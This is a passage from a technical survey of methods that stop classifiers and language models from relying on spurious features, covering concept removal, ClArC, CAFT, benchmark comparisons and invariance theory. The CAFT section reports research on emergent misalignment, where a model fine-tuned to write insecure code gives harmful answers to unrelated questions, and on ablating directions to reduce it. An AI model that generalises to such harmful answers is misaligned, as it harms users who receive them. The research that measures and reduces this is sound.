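Removal can also take away the intended feature. In the toy Waterbirds data with equal numbers of both birds, the bird predicts the background 95% of the time. INLP would remove the background first and then, because the bird still predicts the background, remove the bird as well. LEACE would turn (b, 2s) into (b − 0.9s, 0). The first number becomes ±0.1 for typical photographs and ±1.9 for exceptions. Its sign still identifies the bird, but a little noise would hide it in typical photographs, where only a tenth of the signal is left. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. In this example it could only rescale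 the remaining number, so the ratio between 0.1 and 1.9 would stay the same.

Fitting LEACE on balanced photographs avoids the problem, because LEACE then gives (b, 0). If every background matches the bird, LEACE removes everything, so a supervisor who wants to remove a cue present in all the training data must find its direction some other way.

### The ClArC methods

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) applies concept removal to an artefact that someone has found in the training data, such as the source tag on the horse pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which extended SpRAy, introduced it. The user collects images with and without the artefact and fits a direction v that separates their activations at one layer. The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces each activation vector h with

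h − (v·(h − m))v,

where m is the average for images without the artefact. Every image then has the same component along v as an average clean image. The network needs no retraining, but the change affects all classes, including any for which v carries legitimate information.

RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes the network with the penalty (v·∇_h f)², where f is the network's output, instead of editing the activations directly. It applies the idea of Ross and colleagues to a hidden layer rather than the input, and uses a single direction rather than a mask for every image. If f is the score for one class, the penalty can discourage the network from using the artefact for that class while still allowing it for the others. How the two versions compare in practice depends heavily on their tuning.

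### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

P-ClArC changes a network that has already learned a shortcut. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove directions during training instead, so that a language model has less reason to learn to use them. Their method, CAFT, has four steps:

1. Find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the new ones, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many directions, only a few of which are active at once.
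2. Judge the directions. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and selects those that represent an unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the unchanged training data while projecting out the selected directions. The projection affects both the activations and the gradients.
4. Run the resulting model normally, without any projection.

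Finding the directions requires only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, with no examples of the situation where the model would go wrong. SHIFT, an earlier method, uses similar human judgements to remove features from an already trained classifier.

The toy classifier shows why the model can run without the projection after training. If the background coordinate is set to zero during training, the background weight gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. A classifier that starts with zero weights therefore learns to use only the bird, even if the background matches the bird in every training image, and it still ignores the background when the projection is switched off. For the same reason, projection doesn't undo a reliance that existed before fine-tuning.

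The first task was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed directions that responded to text about crime, violence or secrecy. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave misaligned answers about ten times less often. With PCA, the rate was 18 times lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times lower for Mistral-Small-24B. Training on fewer examples gave more misalignment than CAFT for the same amount of insecure code, so CAFT's effect was not only due to the model learning less. Removing random directions, or the top-ranked ones without judging their relevance, also helped less.

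*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger effect from removing one subspace from the activations during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 27.7% misaligned answers, removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%, and removing the chosen subspace gave none in 2,100 responses. After a second pass through the data, the rates were 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.024% with the chosen subspace removed. A commenter on the CAFT post noted that work on persona vectors gets a similar result from the opposite intervention. That work adds the unwanted direction during training, so the model doesn't need to learn it.

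The other two CAFT tasks had a spurious cue in all the training data. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to answer although both had the same correct choice. The test data reversed the relation. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAEs worked better than PCA on these tasks.

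CAFT failed on a pair of questions, one about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. Both concern grammar, and kh4dien and colleagues found it difficult to isolate directions for only one of them. They don't claim that CAFT is the best method for these tasks. For emergent misalignment, they expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better when such examples are available.

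### The cost of a mark and of a wrong mark

| Method | What someone has to supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, CDEP | A mask for each example, or for some of them | The spurious feature also lies inside the relevant area |
| eX2L | The spurious feature's value for each example | Both features occupy the same place |
| INLP, LEACE | Concept labels for a fitting set | Skewed data make removal take the intended feature too |
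| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Images with and without one artefact | The direction mixes the artefact with something useful |
| CAFT | One judgement for each candidate direction | Nobody finds or recognizes the right direction |

Drawing masks by hand is impractical for a large dataset. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that a program can draw them if the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognize, as the skin patches were. A single judgement about a direction applies to the whole dataset, but making it requires reading many examples. kh4dien and colleagues found that a language model was still worse at this than a person. CAFT with PCA also needs an extra fine-tuning run to find the directions.

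A direction can also be slightly wrong. Suppose every toy Waterbirds photograph has a matching background and the trainer removes a direction at an angle a to the true background direction. The number that remains for each photograph is

cos(a)·b ± 2 sin(a)·s,

with a plus sign if the projection leaves some of the background behind and a minus sign if it overcorrects. While the angle is below about 26.6°, a classifier trained on this number still gets the exceptions right. Above that, it fits the training photographs perfectly and gets every exception wrong. The limit depends on how strong the spurious feature is. If the background were five times as strong as the bird instead of twice, the limit would be about 11.3°.

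The model can still use any direction that the projection misses. Even a perfect projection rules out only particular concepts, so kh4dien and colleagues warn that the model may learn another unwanted generalization that nobody anticipated. Training accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the new shortcut would fit the training data as well as the old one.

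## Tuning and comparing the methods under equal conditions

Ordinary training (ERM) had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 23.7% in the experiments of Medina and colleagues, 60.0% in those of Sagawa and colleagues, and 85.5% in those of Idrissi and colleagues. That spread is larger than most reported gains over ERM. It probably reflects how many settings the researchers tried, which validation data they used to choose among them, and whether those data had group labels. A new method can therefore look better than ERM just because researchers tuned it more carefully.

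### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried to remove these differences. Their testbed, DomainBed, compares fourteen methods on seven image datasets. Two are synthetic, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. In Rotated MNIST, the environments differ in the angle of the digits. The other five datasets have natural environments. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, and ran the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

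They compared three rules for choosing among the settings:

1. Training-environment validation holds out a fifth of each training environment and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on those examples together. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
2. Leave-one-environment-out validation trains without each training environment in turn and measures accuracy on the missing one. It assumes that the test environment comes from the same distribution of environments as the training ones.
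3. Test-environment validation uses examples from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

The table shows test accuracy for four of the methods. CORAL trains a network so that its features have the same mean and covariance in every environment.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ERM | All datasets, IRM | All datasets, group DRO | All datasets, CORAL |
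|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Leave one environment out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 65.0 |
| Test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under the second rule, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 made more difference than the choice of method, raising ERM's accuracy by about 3.7 points.

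Many of these methods are equivalent to ERM when their penalty weight is zero, so close results are expected. IRM's deficit under the first rule also comes mostly from one dataset, DomainNet. Without it, IRM averages 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. Group DRO used the environments as its groups here, so its result is little evidence of how well it works when someone has labelled the spurious feature.

### Choosing a model without knowing the shift

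On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 52.0% or 67.7% depending on the selection rule. The two-feature version of the data used earlier shows why. Suppose the hidden environment is the one where colour agrees with only 10% of the labels. In the two training environments, a classifier that uses only colour has accuracies of 90% and 80%, and one that uses only shape has 75% in both. Training-environment validation therefore selects the colour classifier, which averages 85% against 75% for shape. Leaving out one environment at a time gives the same averages and selects the same classifier, which scores 10% on the test data.

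A rule that preferred the most even accuracy across environments would pick shape, but it would also reject an intended feature that was noisier in one environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule contains an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test environment, and attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

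WILDS (Koh and colleagues, 2021) later collected datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals, and Yang and colleagues compared methods for subpopulation shift in 2023. Delzer and Bender list both among benchmark studies that often gave mixed results and sometimes found that ERM matched or beat the newest methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that even under DomainBed's protocol, information about the test data can leak in through the choice of which settings to search, and recommends testing each method on several test environments.

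### Five corrections with very little data

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) on data with few examples and strong spurious correlations. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
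| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17, breast tissue | Signs of metastasis | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles, ovarian tissue | Number of cell layers | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each have two versions of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, it matches the label in 98% of one class and is evenly split in the other. Each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles, with 1,507 images, kept its natural proportions.

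For each dataset version, the researchers first trained a ResNet-18 by ERM, then used each of the five methods to try to correct that same network. Before correction, the network's worst-group test accuracy was below 10% in four of the nine cases.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

CFKD doesn't use group labels. It uses the biased model to produce edited images and asks a teacher to label them:

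1. Train an image generator on the same biased data.
2. Use the generator to make small, realistic changes to an image until the biased model changes its prediction.
3. Ask the teacher, ideally a human expert, which class the edited image belongs to.
4. If the teacher still sees the original class, the model changed its answer for a bad reason. Add the edited image to the data with its original label, and discard the other edits.
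5. Fine-tune the model on the enlarged dataset and repeat if necessary.

The toy Waterbirds classifier has the logit b + 3.6s, which is 4.6 for a waterbird on water. Swapping the bird lowers the logit to 2.6, while swapping the background lowers it to −2.6 and flips the prediction. A search for a small change that flips the prediction therefore turns the water into land. The teacher still labels the image a waterbird, so the new example joins the rarest group. This procedure doesn't require anyone to identify the background as the problem, and it can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background.

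CFKD uses feedback accuracy to choose when to stop. This is the share of edits for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, and it rises as the model comes to rely on the same features as the teacher.

### Results with true group labels

For every method except CFKD, the researchers chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation set. The table shows average group accuracy on test images when the four methods other than CFKD had true group labels. The last row gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the nine cases.

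| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
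| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. Its lead was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and averaged 2.9 points more than RR-ClArC. It lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited tissue images and couldn't tell why.

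The conditions were also less equal than they appear in the table. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. It judged four edits for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per dataset version. A human expert in the teacher's place could instead have given all 1,000 original images a group label. Bender was also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

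DFR and group DRO, however, were at a disadvantage. DFR had no held-out examples, only 32 training images that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Group DRO had the same problem because it started from the trained network instead of replacing ERM from the beginning. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

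### Results with labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments with group labels from SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine cases. Automatic clustering almost always failed, so they mostly had to draw the clusters by hand on plots. The table shows average group accuracy, first with true labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Data | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
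|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

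Wrong group labels clearly explain some of the losses. On Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. But on Squares its labels were almost perfect, and P-ClArC's accuracy still fell by 9 points in one version while RR-ClArC's rose by 7 in the other. These differences must come mostly from chance in training and tuning, and they are as large as many of the gaps between methods in the previous table.

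### Tuning on two examples

If a minority group has two validation images, classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's measured accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. One more correct image in a majority group of 98 raises the average by about a quarter of a point.

A large search can find a bad model that happens to classify two images from a minority group correctly. The options listed for P-ClArC allow up to 156 combinations, not counting the choice of epochs. If each model were right on only 20% of the minority group and the models made independent mistakes, about six of them would classify both images correctly. Real models share many mistakes, so the number could be quite different, but a perfect score on two images is very weak evidence either way.

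In several cases in the study, the model that did best on validation data did not do best on test data. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC removed the direction at the first layer of the network, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, the researchers chose a P-ClArC model with a test accuracy of 76.6%, although computing the direction differently would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on Smiling with SpRAy labels, the model ranked first on validation data scored 57.0%, while the one ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best model found with true labels. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because the researchers tuned little besides its weight penalty.

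### What 20 minority examples can show

Twenty examples are better than two but still leave a wide margin. Suppose a model classifies 16 of them correctly, so its measured accuracy p is 0.8. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 250 examples. For two correct answers out of two, the interval runs from 34% to 100%.

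Comparing two models on the same 20 examples helps a little, because only the examples that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Even so, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs at least six such examples, all favouring the same model, which is a difference of 30 points in accuracy.

Taking the minimum or maximum of several measured accuracies biases the result. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 80% and 20 examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 71%. If 20 settings each have a true accuracy of 80% on one of these groups, and their mistakes are independent, the highest measured accuracy will average about 95%. The reported accuracy therefore has to come from examples that were not used to choose the settings.

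### Several spurious features at once

Each experiment by Delzer and Bender had one designated spurious feature, but SpRAy sometimes found others. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar at the edge, and CelebA images by background colour. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to the other spurious features when a method suppresses one.

A linear model like the one used for partial edits shows how reliance can shift. Suppose each image has one intended feature and two spurious ones, a background and an object beside the main one. In training, each feature has mean y (the label, +1 or −1) and variance 1, so least squares gives each a weight of 1/4. If someone randomizes the backgrounds, the background's weight falls to zero and the weights on the intended feature and the object rise to 1/3 each. In the table, "unusual" means the feature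 indicates the wrong class on average.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after randomizing backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both spurious features usual | 96% | 92% |
| Only the background unusual | 72% | 92% |
| Only the object unusual | 72% | 50% |
| Both unusual | 28% | 50% |

The correction raises worst-group accuracy from 28% to 50%, but it lowers accuracy from 72% to chance when only the object is misleading, because the background had been compensating for the object.

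Li and colleagues avoid relying on worst-group accuracy for this reason. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car on an urban or rural background with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The label is whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 training images listed in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The researchers instead report three gaps, which measure how far accuracy falls below its ordinary level when the background, the object or both don't match the label. They found that even methods designed to correct shortcuts often reduced reliance on one but increased reliance on the other.

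Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop over the models tested was 10.7 points. Larger models with more training data depended on the watermark less, but all of them still depended on it to some extent.

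One of their examples is a network trained on images with altered textures to make it rely less on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more. But the evidence is mixed, because over all classes the watermark lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. ImageNet also has only 50 validation images per class, so the 12-point difference on cartons amounts to six images.

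The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses one kind of data augmentation for each known shortcut. They report that it reduces a model's reliance on several shortcuts at once without increasing its reliance on any. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to list the shortcuts. For language models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the interaction between several shortcuts as an open problem, which is harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

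### A procedure for comparing corrections

1. Fix the selection rule before training anything, and write down what it assumes about the data the model will meet. Choosing settings on shifted data, as in the recent IRM experiments on text, shows what a method could achieve with information that its users may not have.

2. Give ERM the same network, the same number of settings and the same validation data. Data augmentation also has to match. In an earlier version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, so random changes of colour can themselves correct a reliance on colour. They add that someone who wants to classify cartoons would usually do best to label a few cartoons. If a correction needs 100 specially labelled examples, ERM should be able to train on them too.

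3. Report all the supervision used, including group labels in the validation set, masks, balanced data behind a teacher model, and the judgement of whoever inspected the clusters.

4. Give the number of examples in the smallest group next to its accuracy, with an interval. When the group is too small to tune on, search fewer settings. Repeating the whole process, including the search, shows how much of a gain is due to luck. Repeating only the final training run doesn't.

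5. Before and after the correction, test features that nobody tried to correct. In Waterbirds this could mean changing the light or cropping the picture as well as swapping the background. With two known features, measure accuracy when each is unusual alone and when both are.

6. Measure the cost on ordinary data, and on cases where the suppressed feature was useful. Consistency training made language models ignore correct cues along with wrong ones, and flipped pairs probably made some reward models undervalue lists that people liked. Accuracy on misleading examples alone would have hidden both effects.

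Weighing a correction's losses against its gains requires an estimate of how common exceptions will be. A correction that lowers accuracy by c points on typical examples and raises it by g points on exceptions improves overall accuracy only when exceptions make up more than c/(c + g) of the data. With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 27, the threshold is 10%. Exceptions are 5% of the training photographs in Waterbirds, so such a correction would lower average accuracy unless they were at least twice as common in use. It could still be worth making if mistakes on exceptions did more harm than mistakes on typical examples.

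## What cannot be learned when the right invariance is unknown

Researchers could make the comparisons so far because they knew which feature was spurious and had correct labels to test against. Without that knowledge, a method can keep the wrong feature, and researchers may never be able to tell from the training data alone.

### One table, two histories

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and a label that is 0 or 1 equally often. In the pooled data, x₁ matches the label 75% of the time and x₂ matches it 85% of the time, and the two features are independent given the label. Two different pairs of equal-sized environments could have produced these data.

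In history 1, x₁ is the intended feature and matches 75% of the labels in both environments, while x₂ matches 80% in environment A and 90% in B. This is Colored MNIST, with x₁ as shape and x₂ as colour. In history 2, x₂ is the intended feature and matches 85% of the labels in both environments, while x₁ matches 80% in A and 70% in B. The table gives the percentage of examples of each kind.

| Features that match the label | History 1, A | History 1, B | History 2, A | History 2, B | Pooled, either history |
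|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Only x₁ | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Only x₂ | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled data gets the same input under both histories, so it has no basis for returning different classifiers. Suppose the spurious feature later matches only 10% of the labels. A classifier that follows x₁ then scores 75% under history 1 and 10% under history 2, and one that follows x₂ scores 10% and 85%. More data would only make the values in the last column more precise.

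The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled distribution of this kind also has another possible history with different intended features. If v is the intended feature, s the spurious one and y the label, the other history draws s first, then y given s, then v given both:

P(s) P(y | s) P(v | y, s) = P(v, s, y).

The product is always the original distribution, but the label now depends directly on s.

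To test this on images, they built a version of Colored MNIST that follows history 2, so colour is the intended feature and shape is spurious. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL, which infers environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM given only the intended feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |

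ERM does well in the last column because colour is both the intended feature and the more predictive one. EIIL's reference model relies on the spurious feature in only one of the two datasets. Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness in Colored MNIST. When they reduced the label noise until shape predicted the label better than colour, ERM worked well and EIIL failed.

### What an auxiliary variable has to satisfy

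Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of collection. A function ρ assigns examples to environments using only Z. ZIN trains ρ to maximize the invariance penalty, and trains the classifier to keep both the loss and the penalty low. The penalty measures how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier.

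Write H(y | a) for the lowest average loss that a classifier can reach when it knows a. ZIN then needs two conditions:

1. H(y | v, ρ(Z)) = H(y | v) for every ρ. Once the intended features v are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
2. For each spurious feature s, some ρ makes H(y | s) − H(y | s, ρ(Z)) greater than zero by a fixed margin. Some split by Z must therefore expose every spurious feature as unstable.

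Suppose that in history 1 all the examples from environment A are older than those from B, and Z is the date. The best loss from colour alone is 0.423 without the date and 0.413 with it. For shape alone, it is 0.562 either way, so both conditions hold. Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to select the intended features from a list of measured ones. They also have a result for linear mixtures of features, but none for general nonlinear networks.

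Researchers simulated a case in which a condition fails. The spurious relation varied along only one of two map coordinates, and they measured the lowest accuracy over four test environments.

| Information used to form environments | Lowest test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3 |
| The coordinate along which the relation varies | 77.2 |
| The other coordinate | 16.8 |
| The input features | 26.0 |
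| The input features and the label | 58.9 |

The uninformative coordinate gave almost no improvement over ERM, which scored 16.6%. The last two rows fail for a different reason. A split computed from the label can encode the label, which breaks the first condition, and a split computed from the inputs can carry information about the label through the spurious feature. EIIL computes its split from the label, so it has no general guarantee, though it sometimes works.

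On CelebA, the task was to recognize smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3% when Z was seven other annotated attributes, but gave no gain when Z was one attribute. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which are probably easier to see on a smiling face, so the first condition may not have held exactly.

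### Why the same data cannot confirm the conditions

Both conditions refer to the intended and spurious features, which are what the method is supposed to find. Recording Z doesn't remove this circularity.

Suppose Z is the site where annotators labelled each example. x₁ matches 75% of the labels at both sites, while x₂ matches 80% at one and 90% at the other. Under history 1, x₂ is spurious. But x₂ could also be the intended feature, with more careful annotators at one site than at the other, and x₁ could be a stamp that a clerk adds after labelling. The joint distribution of x₁, x₂, the label and the site is identical in the two cases, so ZIN would keep x₁ even when it is the stamp.

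If no feature's relation to the label changes with a particular Z, the data can show that this Z is useless. When a relation does change, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether the change comes from a spurious feature or from the labelling, without knowing how the data arose. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many auxiliary variables as possible, provided that none is a direct cause or effect of the label and that any path from Z to the label passes through the intended features.

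A partly unsuitable Z can still help. In one test, a model learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and was then tested in Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, and ZIN with location reached 66.1%. Climate variables violate the first condition because they help to predict land cover directly, but ZIN still reached 62.5% with them.

### The same result for graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reach a similar result for graphs, such as molecules represented by their atoms and bonds. Each graph contains an invariant subgraph, whose relation to the label is stable, and another part whose relation to the label varies.

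In one example, the invariant subgraph matches 80% of the labels in both environments, and the spurious one matches 90% in one and 70% in the other. Both match 80% of the pooled labels, so swapping them leaves the pooled data unchanged. Creating new environments doesn't solve the problem. Some methods split each graph into a supposedly invariant part and a remainder, then combine parts from different graphs and keep the label that came with the first part. If the method has confused the two parts, the truly invariant subgraph matches only half the labels in the new graphs, while the spurious one remains as predictive as before.

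Chen and colleagues tested this on synthetic graphs with three classes. The column headings give the strength of the invariant relation, followed by the strength of the spurious one. MoleOOD and GIL infer environments, and GREA generates them.

| Method | 80% / 60% | 80% / 70% | 80% / 90% | 70% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM, network that selects a subgraph | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
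| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

MoleOOD did worse than ERM in every column and was close to chance in the last. GIL beat plain ERM in the first two, but ERM with a network that selects a subgraph did too, so the inferred environments probably contributed nothing.

GALA, Chen and colleagues' own method, trains an assistant model by ERM, separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from the rest, and looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. Their theory assumes that every spurious relation varies between environments, and that the invariant and spurious relations are never equally strong. Chen and colleagues present the second assumption as resolving Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

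But it isn't enough on its own, because both histories satisfy it. The spurious feature is stronger in both environments of history 1 and weaker in both environments of history 2, yet the pooled table is the same. If the assistant followed only the more predictive feature, x₂, then x₁ would match 75% of the labels in both sets under either history, and GALA would always keep x₁. GALA's success in all four columns must therefore depend on something else, perhaps on which features the assistant network learns. On eight more realistic datasets, GALA averaged 73.6% and ERM 65.8%, but most of that gap comes from a graph version of Colored MNIST, and over the other seven it is 2.2 points.

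### Group weights on wrong labels

All these examples assume that the labels reflect the intended feature, apart from random noise. But a weak supervisor can make systematic errors on exactly the inputs that a correction emphasizes.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs of waterbirds, 950 over water and 50 over land. The supervisor labels all 950 birds over water correctly but labels 30 of the 50 over land "landbird". If training gives the two backgrounds equal total weight, each photograph over land counts 19 times as much as each one over water. Wrong labels still outnumber right ones 30 to 20 among the photographs over land, and their share of the total weight rises from 3% to 30%.

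Group DRO leads to the same mistake if the groups are the two backgrounds. A classifier that gives each of these birds a 97% probability of being a waterbird is always right, but its average loss against the supervisor's labels is 0.03 over water and 2.1 over land. Group DRO therefore raises the weight of the photographs over land and pushes the predicted probability of "waterbird" there towards 40%, so the classifier answers "landbird". Validation on the supervisor's labels would favour this change, because on birds over land the correct classifier has a measured accuracy of 40% and the wrong one 60%.

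Defining the groups by label and background, as Sagawa and colleagues did, instead puts the 30 wrongly labelled birds in the large group of landbirds on land and gives extra weight only to the 20 correctly labelled ones. That would help unless the supervisor also labels some landbirds as waterbirds. If this happened to 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds, those 35 photographs would join the 20 in the group that gets extra weight, and outnumber them.

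*Just Train Twice* could favor either the correct or the wrong labels, because it makes 50 copies of each example whose label differs from its first model's prediction. If the first model classifies all 50 birds as landbirds, the method copies the 20 correctly labeled examples, which would then outweigh the wrongly labeled ones 1,000 to 30. If the first model classifies every bird correctly, the method copies the 30 wrongly labeled examples, which would outweigh the correctly labeled ones 1,500 to 20, so the better first model leads to the worse result.

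### A stable error counts as invariant

Environments don't remove a systematic error either. For the usual losses, the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues accepts a representation Φ if the average label given Φ(x) = h is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in them. Now replace the true label with the supervisor's label ỹ, and suppose the supervisor applies the same rule everywhere, so that E[ỹ | x] = g(x) in every environment. If Φ(x) = g(x), then

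E[ỹ | g(x) = h] = h

in every environment, so g satisfies the constraint. No other function of the input predicts ỹ with a lower squared error or cross-entropy, so IRM's best solution is to copy the supervisor's rule, including its errors.

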